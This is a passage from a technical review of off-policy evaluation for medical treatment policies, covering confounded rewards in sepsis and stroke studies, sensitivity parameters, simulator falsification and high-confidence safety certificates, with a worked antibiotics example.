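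The dispute did not establish whether the policy would increase or reduce deaths. The policy's creators called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. A later study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios to examine how the policy's advice affects doctors' prescriptions. Such an experiment can show whether doctors follow the advice, but not whether patients benefit.

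Other groups continued to learn policies from records. For example, Choi, Oh and colleagues used 16,744 admissions in *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*. *Position* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, found that many studies had left out simple comparisons such as random policies and supervised learning. When the review included these comparisons, reinforcement learning sometimes did worse. Results also changed considerably with the definition of the reward.

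### A stroke policy whose advantage depended on the reward

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined the effect of the reward in detail, using a Korean stroke registry with 129,033 admissions. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. A policy chooses one of six drug strategies, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin, in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main reward is based on a seven-point disability score three months later.

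The study includes five families of learning algorithms and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. When all five families used the same reward, none showed an improvement over the clinicians. Rhee then varied the reward for one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. With a standard reward, the learned policy's value as estimated by FQE was 0.0069 higher than the clinicians' (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours, the estimated gain was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

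On the disability scale, 0.0101 is about 0.06 points, and doctors usually regard one point as the smallest difference that matters. The p-values are also too small, because the tests assume that 15 fits to overlapping parts of the same data are independent.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's later disability score without using treatment data. Rhee then replaced the disability score with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The prediction explained 70% of the variation in disability scores. The deterioration penalty could be adjusted in the same way.

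| Disability score | Deterioration penalty | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Raw | Raw | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Adjusted | None | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Adjusted | Raw | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted | Adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

Adjusting only the disability score moved the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065. Rhee reports this drop as 218.6% of the difference between the second and last rows and attributes it to "reward-embedded confounding". The percentage is best read as a sign of instability, because the learned policy looks significantly worse than the clinicians under one of the adjusted rewards.

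Three other checks gave similar results. With disability after one year as the outcome, a gain of 0.0133 became −0.0004 after adjustment. A simpler method, which fits separate outcome models for patients with and without statins, gave a benefit of 0.0355 before adjustment and 0.0088 after it, but this check is not fully independent because it uses the same predictions. The third check, a direct analysis of repeat strokes, did not use those predictions and found no significant reduction in ischaemic strokes from any of the treatments compared.

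The E-value, a common check for unobserved confounding, did not reveal how fragile this result was. It is the risk ratio with which an unobserved confounder would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which would mean that only an extraordinarily strong confounder could explain the gain away. Rhee argues that E-values do not cover confounding carried by the reward. But the figure also comes from an unusual conversion that divides the gain by its standard error, so it rises with the precision of the estimate. Under other assumptions about that error, Rhee's formula gives 36 or 302. The usual conversion divides by the spread of outcomes among patients and would give only about 1.2, so a correctly computed E-value would have revealed the problem.

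The problem Rhee diagnoses also differs from the hidden confounding that sensitivity models address, because the records contain severity on arrival. Subtracting a prediction based on arrival data lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so it should not change the true difference between two given policies. The estimate can still change because the algorithm learns a different policy for each reward, because FQE makes smaller errors once the largest source of variation is removed, or because the prediction used 743 variables while the policy's state had only 421. Only the last reason involves confounders hidden from FQE, and the experiments do not separate the three.

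It is also unclear whether all 743 variables were known on arrival. Rhee says they were, but the variables removed to form the policy's state appear to include discharge scores and length of stay. The prediction model reportedly dropped only six treatment indicators, so it may have used discharge scores. If it did, the adjustment subtracted part of any treatment effect along with severity. Rhee estimates that the adjustment removes at most 27% of a true effect, but that calculation assumes the variables predate treatment.

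The same adjustment could not have revealed a confounder missing from the records. In the antibiotics example, the patients' records on arrival don't distinguish them, so the best prediction is 0.6 for everyone. Subtracting 0.6 from the success rates of 0.78 and 0.42 gives 0.18 and −0.18, which leaves the false benefit at 0.36.

The learned policy was never tested in a trial, so its true gain is unknown. The study shows that the apparent gain was tiny and depended on how the reward was defined. It doesn't prove that the clinicians' choices were best, or that adjusted rewards give the right answer elsewhere.

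### How the recommendations change with Λ

Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied robust fitted-Q iteration to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, again with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is 1 for leaving hospital, −1 for death and 0 otherwise. They first tested whether the recorded state left out useful history. The previous state improved predictions at 13 of 17 time steps, and the one before it did so at 8 of 16. Earlier states showed no clear benefit, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou added only the two previous states to the current one.

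They chose plausible values of Λ with their benchmark, which hides each recorded variable in turn. The 90th percentile of the resulting values was 1.42 and the 99th was 2.48, but unrecorded confounders could have a stronger influence than either value implies.

At Λ = 1, which assumes no confounding, the learned policy recommends an even mix of four options: little or no treatment, mainly fluids, mainly vasopressors, or both. As Λ rises, the policy moves many patients from the first two options to mainly vasopressors and recommends both for somewhat more patients. The robust method lowers an action's value more if clinicians rarely chose it or if its worst results were very bad. Clinicians in the records used fluids heavily, so rarity probably does not explain why the policy recommends them less often.

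Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that the shift towards vasopressors agrees with clinical studies that warn against too much fluid. The AI Clinician also favoured vasopressors, but it learned from the same database, so its agreement adds little evidence. The true policy values are unknown, so the results couldn't be checked against them, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou say the study is not a medical analysis. The study shows that a recommendation to give only fluids depends on the assumption of no confounding. It can't show that the robust policy would save more patients, because a policy with a better worst case can still have a worse true value.

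### Testing a patient simulator against the records

An analyst could run any policy in a simulator of the human body and so avoid confounded records. But someone has to check the simulator, usually with only the same kind of records to check it against. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, shows that such data can prove a simulator wrong but cannot prove it right without further assumptions.

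In the antibiotics example, a simulator that predicts a value of 0.95 for always treating is wrong, because Manski's upper bound is 0.89. A simulator that predicts 0.78 passes this check, as does one that predicts the true value of 0.6.

Taufiq extends Manski's bounds to quantities such as the average heart rate after a sequence of treatments. For patients who did not receive the whole sequence, he uses the lowest possible heart rate to compute the lower bound and the highest to compute the upper bound, so the range widens as their share of all patients grows.

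Few patients receive any particular long treatment sequence, so Taufiq narrows the bounds by looking at groups in which the sequence was common, such as patients whose blood pressure stayed low. A patient who left the sequence early belongs to the group if their measurements matched the group's description up to that point. If 70% of the group received the full sequence, the bounds span 30% of the range of possible values. Unlike the backward recursions for bounds, this calculation does not require a Markov state or a memoryless confounder.

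Each test specifies a time, a physiological quantity, a treatment sequence and a patient group. It checks whether the simulator's average lies below the lower bound or above the upper one by more than chance can explain. If it does, the simulator is wrong for that combination, however strong the confounding. But the test can reject an accurate simulator if the limits set for the quantity are too narrow.

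*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023), the paper on which this part of the thesis is based, applies the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator that covers sepsis among other conditions. The comparison uses 11,677 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and groups fluid and vasopressor doses as the AI Clinician does. The paper reports the number of hypotheses and rejections for each physiological quantity, under both the new bounds and Manski's original ones. Developers can use this breakdown to see which outputs to repair, and users can see which ones to distrust.

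The test does not require knowing the true average, because any prediction outside the bounds is wrong as long as the true average lies within them. A prediction inside the bounds is much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the sequence may have been so rare that almost any prediction would pass. Analysts who use a simulator to estimate a policy's value therefore cannot treat a lack of rejections as a margin of error.

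## How large an error margin does a safety claim need?

Before a hospital adopts a policy, someone has to turn the estimate of its value into a safety claim. The claim is that a lower confidence limit on the policy's value is above a threshold, or that an upper confidence limit on the harm it causes is below a threshold. In the antibiotics example, current practice succeeds for 600 of 1,000 patients, so the claim for always treating is that it succeeds more than 60% of the time or, equivalently, fails less than 40% of the time.

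The error margin is the distance between the estimate and the confidence limit. It has to cover sampling, approximation and confounding error, but the best-developed methods cover only sampling error.

### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a lower limit that holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ at any sample size. For each episode, they scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the importance weight. A few of these products, written X, can be enormous. The method therefore lowers every X above a cap c to c and reports

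Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s² are the average and variance of the capped values. Capping can only lower the average, so it can't make the limit too high. A low cap discards real reward and a high cap enlarges the last term, so the method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the limit.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of a standard simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill. From 100,000 episodes, the estimated value was 0.191. The largest X they observed was about 316, but the largest possible X was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the largest possible X, gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000 for a value that cannot be negative. The capped method gave a lower limit of 0.154.

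The proof requires independent episodes, an X that is never negative, and an average X no greater than the policy's value. Hidden confounding can break the last condition. Thomas and colleagues satisfy it because each episode is labeled with the policy that produced it, which gives them the correct denominator of every weight. In the antibiotics example, X is 2 for a treated patient who recovers and 0 for everyone else. Its average is 0.78, but the true value of always treating is 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and c = 2, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.68 for 1,000 records and 0.77 for 100,000.

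The condition is one-sided, so the lower limit is still valid when the average X is below the policy's true value. For never treating, the average X is 0.42 and the true value is 0.6, which makes the limit lower than it needs to be. An analyst who knew that the hidden variable made a policy look worse than it is could use the method unchanged.

Confidence limits that hold at any sample size are usually too pessimistic in practice, according to Jiang and Li, so analysts often assume that the average is normally distributed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared the two approaches on simulated data with a heavy upper tail. Its capped 95% limits were never wrong in 100,000 trials. Limits based on the normal assumption were wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and their error rate approached 5% as the sample grew. The paper calls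 an algorithm "safe" if it returns a policy worse than the threshold with probability at most δ, and "semi-safe" if that guarantee also needs a false but reasonable assumption, such as normality.

### A certificate for always treating

Suppose the hospital will adopt the rule of always treating if a one-sided 95% limit on its value exceeds 0.6. The analyst knows that the blended probability of treatment is 0.5, half of the records show treatment, and the baseline of 0.6 is exact. The analyst only has to estimate the failure rate among treated patients, 0.22 on average, from the sample.

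For Λ up to about 3.5, the worst case gives every treated patient who failed the maximum weight, 1 + Λ. These patients make up 11% of the records, so the lower bound with unlimited data is

1 − 0.11(1 + Λ).

The confounding margin is the distance from 0.78 down to this bound, or 0.11(Λ − 1). The sampling margin for n records is

1.645 × (1 + Λ)/2 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / (n/2)).

With 1,000 records, the margins are as follows:

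| Assumed Λ | Confounding margin | Sampling margin | Lower limit on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.750 |
| 1.5 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.687 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.624 |
| 2.5 | 0.165 | 0.053 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.220 | 0.061 | 0.499 |

The sampling margin doubles between Λ = 1 and Λ = 3 because the worst case puts more weight on a small group of patients. An analyst who uses the standard estimate's sampling margin and then subtracts a separate confounding margin will therefore set the limit too high.

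The true Λ is 4, and always treating is no better than the baseline. An analyst who assumes Λ = 2 may nevertheless certify it:

| Records | Largest Λ at which the claim holds, with average counts | Chance of a false certificate at Λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.53 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.19 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 2.48 | Almost 100% |
| Unlimited | 2.64 | 100% |

The intended error rate was 5%. With few records, the sampling margin is often wide enough to prevent the false certificate by accident. More data narrows the margin and removes that protection.

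The 95% in the certificate applies only if the assumed limit on Λ is correct. The full claim is "if Λ is at most 2, then with 95% confidence the value exceeds 0.6". If the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Λ exceeds 2, the chance of a false certificate could be as high as 24%.

Approximation error interacts with Λ too. In practice, the probability of treatment comes from a fitted model. If that model gave 0.55 instead of 0.5, the bound would become 1 − 0.11(1 + 0.82Λ), which is too high by 0.02 at Λ = 1 and by 0.04 at Λ = 2. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) handles this by letting Λ limit the ratio between the true odds of treatment and the odds from the fitted model. Λ then covers hidden confounding, a badly chosen model and chance errors in fitting, but it has to be larger. With a fitted probability of 0.55, Λ would have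 to be 4.9 instead of 4 to cover the patients with the complication, whose true odds of treatment are 0.25.

A safety claim needs a separate margin for errors in the outcome regression. With several decisions, errors at later steps carry over into the estimates for earlier ones. The margin for confounding also grows with the horizon H. For memoryless confounders with Λ = 1 + ε, Kausik and colleagues put the worst-case error between order εH and order εH².

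### Selection among many policies

Testing two policies, each at an error rate of δ, can raise the overall error rate to 2δ because either test can be wrong. With 20 useless policies and independent 5% tests, the chance of certifying at least one is 64%. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fifth of the data to choose one promising policy and testing only that policy on the rest. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

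The analyst can instead use all the data and compute limits that hold for every candidate at once. The simplest way is to divide δ by the number of candidates. In the antibiotics example with 1,000 records, the claim about always treating then holds up to the following values of Λ:

| Policies compared | Largest Λ at which the claim holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.74 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of policies, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. The increase still matters when effects are small, as they often are in technology companies' experiments. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) want to choose who receives text messages so that more users stay with a service, without a large rise in messaging costs. Their safety claim covers several outcomes, so the correction has to count every pair of policy and protected outcome. If the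 data are split instead, a policy that looks safe in one part often fails the test in the other.

Their solution limits how much the data can influence which policies the algorithm shortlists. The shortlist then depends little on chance patterns in the sample, so the algorithm can test the shortlisted policies on the same data with a smaller correction. On real messaging data, this method found policies that passed the safety test up to 300% more often than other approaches did. It requires known action probabilities from an experiment, so hidden confounding does not arise.

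None of these corrections removes selection bias caused by a hidden variable. In the hidden-coin example, choosing action 1 at all ten decisions appeared to be worth 0.97, but its true value was 0.5. A held-out half of the records would give the same wrong answer, because the coin influenced the clinicians in both halves.

### Is a negative regret estimate enough?

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* both estimate a policy's worst-case regret, the most by which it could do worse than a baseline for a given Λ. A negative figure suggests an improvement. The second paper, by Hess and colleagues, states that a negative estimate guarantees one. But their Corollary 4.7 proves something weaker. With probability 1 − δ,

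true regret ≤ estimate + 4C × [complexity + (5/2) √(log(2/δ) / (2n))],

where C = 2M(1 + 1/Λ + Λ), M is the largest possible size of an outcome, and the complexity term measures how flexible the class of policies is. To guarantee an improvement, the estimate has to be negative by more than the whole second term.

The sign of the estimate alone is not enough to support a safety claim, even if the limit on Λ is correct. If the worst case were true and made a policy slightly worse than the baseline, chance errors would still make the estimate negative almost half the time, however small δ is.

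The second term can be very large. When always treating is compared with a baseline of never treating, and the complexity term is left out, the estimated worst-case regret at Λ = 2 is −0.105. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 3.0, although no regret can exceed 1. The corollary would guarantee an improvement only with about 820,000 records. At Λ = 2.5, it would need about 25 million, because the worst-case gain shrinks to 0.021 while C grows. A one-sided 95% normal margin for the same comparison would need about 260 records at Λ = 2 and 7,900 at Λ = 2.5. The formula is useful for proving that the error vanishes with more data, but it is too loose to use as a practical margin. It also doesn't account for errors in the fitted action probabilities and cutoffs.

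Kallus and Zhou are more careful about their own guarantee, promising a strict improvement only if their worst-case regret is "sufficiently negative". Their finite-sample term is divided by the smallest true probability of any action, which can be as low as 1/(1 + Λ) in the antibiotics example. In both papers, then, allowing for more confounding also increases the number of records needed.

### How evaluation error becomes a bad choice

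Suppose the analyst can show that every candidate's estimate V̂ is within e of its true value V, where e covers all three kinds of error. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate then costs at most 2e:

V(best) ≤ V̂(best) + e ≤ V̂(chosen) + e ≤ V(chosen) + 2e.

The chosen policy's lead reduces this limit. If its estimate exceeds another policy's by g, the other policy can be better by at most 2e − g. In the antibiotics example, the two estimates are 0.78 and 0.42, and each is wrong by 0.18. The gap of 0.36 equals 2e, so never treating cannot be better than always treating, and the two policies are in fact equally good.

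A pessimistic analyst chooses the policy with the highest lower limit on its value. If all the limits are valid, the loss from this choice is at most V(best) − L(best), where V is a policy's true value and L is its lower limit. This bound depends only on the margin for the best policy, so very uncertain estimates for bad policies don't increase it. But if the best policy's limit is very loose, the analyst may reject that policy. *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the analyst chooses a policy worth 0.3 with a lower limit of 0.2 over one worth 0.8 with a lower limit of 0.1.

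They also show by simulation that more data can make pessimistic choices worse. Their process has three decisions and four hidden states, but one of the proxies has only two values, too few to identify policy values. They fit bridge functions and choose among six policies in two ways, by the highest estimate and by the highest estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. The table shows the average regret relative to the best of the six:

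| Episodes | Highest estimate | Highest penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| 8,000 | 0.023 | 0.122 |
| 32,000 | 0.000 | 0.171 |
| 128,000 | 0.000 | 0.180 |

With 128,000 episodes, the pessimistic method selected a policy that acts at random in all 20 runs, possibly because the penalty includes a part of the bridge function that the data cannot determine. This part does not necessarily shrink with more data.

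The result depended heavily on which candidate policies were available. Adding a seventh candidate, a copy of the behaviour policy learned from the records, reduced the pessimistic method's regret at 128,000 episodes from 0.181 to 0.036. In five new simulated environments, adding the copy reduced average regret from 0.261 to 0.040. Sayah Varg and colleagues then swapped the rewards of the two actions, so that the behaviour policy usually chose the worse one. Adding the copy then raised average regret from 0.137 to 0.269, although with only five environments the increase could be due to chance. Their penalties are heuristic and do not give valid confidence limits, so the results are a reason for caution about this kind of implementation but do not contradict the guarantees for pessimistic methods.

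Comparing policies directly often requires a much smaller margin than bounding each one separately. Sayah Varg and colleagues illustrate this with two policies worth 2 + u and u, where u is an unknown number between −10 and 10. The first policy is always better by 2, even though each value is highly uncertain. In the antibiotics example, consider one policy that treats a random 60% of patients and another that treats a random 50%. At Λ = 4, subtracting their separate ranges gives a difference between −0.35 and 0.40. But the policies differ for only a tenth of patients, so the difference is a tenth of the effect of antibiotics. That effect lies between −0.15 and 0.60, so the difference lies between −0.015 and 0.06.

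### Claims about a different setting

A certificate based on one hospital's records may not hold at another, even if the analyst has removed all confounding. Suppose antibiotics cure 70% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones at both hospitals. Always treating has a value of 0.64 at the first hospital, where 20% of cases are severe, but only 0.55 at the second, where half are. A claim that the value exceeds 0.6 would therefore hold only at the first.

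*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines data from several sources. One source might show how patients of each severity respond, and another might show how common each severity is in the target hospital. The method uses instruments and proxies to remove confounding, builds a confidence set around each estimated part, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over those sets. The paper bounds how far this policy's value can fall below that of the best policy. The bound depends on approximation error, estimation error, differences between the source and target settings, coverage and the sample size N. For a single decision and bounded linear function classes of fixed dimension, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

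The guarantee includes no margin for error from a failed causal assumption. If an instrument affects outcomes directly, or if patients' responses differ between the hospitals in a way the analyst has ruled out, the confidence sets can shrink around the wrong value. A sensitivity analysis would have to add a margin for this error.

### Averages and single outcomes

A policy can keep the average outcome within a limit and still severely harm a minority of patients. Ek and colleagues instead compute a limit on the next patient's loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α, where a loss is any measure of how bad the outcome is. The guarantee holds at any sample size if the assumed Λ is large enough.

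The method splits the records in two. For each record, it computes the lowest and highest weights that Λ allows. To test a candidate limit, it gives each record its lowest weight if the loss is at or below the limit and its highest weight if the loss is above, then computes the share of the total weight at or below the limit. The new patient's weight is unknown, so the method bounds it using the other half of the records and counts it as above the limit. The method reports the smallest limit whose share is high enough.

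Ek and colleagues applied it to seafood and blood mercury, using a survey of 1,107 people. High consumption meant more than 12 servings of fish or shellfish in the past month. For women, the estimated average under high consumption was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guidance value of 8 for women of child-bearing age, so a claim based on the average would have treated high consumption as safe. But they could certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8 if there were no confounding, and about 50% at Λ = 3. For low consumption, the figure was about 95% at every Λ from 1 to 3.

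In simulations with a true Λ of 2, the limits were invalid when the analyst assumed Λ = 1. At Λ = 3 they were valid but conservative, and using four times as many records did not make them less conservative. Raising Λ weakened the limits much more when the records seldom showed one of the actions for some kinds of people. In the hardest case, raising Λ to 3 reduced the highest probability at which the method could give a useful limit from around 90% to just above 60%.

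For a success-or-failure outcome, the average equals the probability of success for the next patient. With unlimited records in the antibiotics example and Λ = 2, the method would certify a 64% chance of success, whereas the sharp bound is 67%. The method's figure is lower because it does not require the weights to add up to the number of patients.

The guarantee for a single outcome is an average over the patients who might arrive. A 95% limit could hold for nearly everyone under 70 and fail for most people over 80, so a hospital that needs a guarantee for each group has to compute separate limits, each from fewer records.

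### Blocked policies and false certificates

Wide margins can block useful policies. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact confidence limits based on importance sampling can need too much data for fields such as robotics, where data are scarce. Approximate limits reduce the sampling margin but make the error rate less certain, and they leave the confounding margin unchanged.

The same antibiotics records could come from hospitals where always treating has different values. At the hospital where clinicians toss a coin, the records are unconfounded and always treating is worth 0.78. Requiring the safety claim to hold at Λ = 4 would block a policy that gives 18 more recoveries per 100 patients there than current practice. At the original hospital, adopting the policy gains nothing and exposes patients to unnecessary treatment. At a third hospital, the true value could be 0.4875,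 and adopting the policy would lose about 11 recoveries per 100 patients. If 0.78 and 0.4875 were the only possible values, adopting the policy would raise the expected number of recoveries whenever the probability of 0.78 was above 38%, but that probability cannot be estimated from the records.

False certificates can be hard to withdraw. Kallus and Zhou recount that doctors increasingly prescribed hormone replacement therapy for prevention without trial evidence, and that prescriptions fell by 80% after the Women's Health Initiative trial. Refusing a certificate leaves current practice in place and allows a later test. This is a good reason for wide margins when current practice is acceptable, but a weaker one when it is harmful, because every delay prolongs the harm to patients.

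The hospital could also apply the always-treat policy to a random tenth of patients and leave the rest to the clinicians. At Λ = 4, the worst-case value of this mixed policy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4875 = 0.589, so the hospital risks losing about 11 recoveries per 1,000 patients, compared with 113 under full adoption. The 100 randomly chosen patients in each 1,000 would also provide unconfounded evidence. If always treating succeeded 78% of the time, their results would typically give a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 0.71, enough to support the claim with no assumption about Λ.
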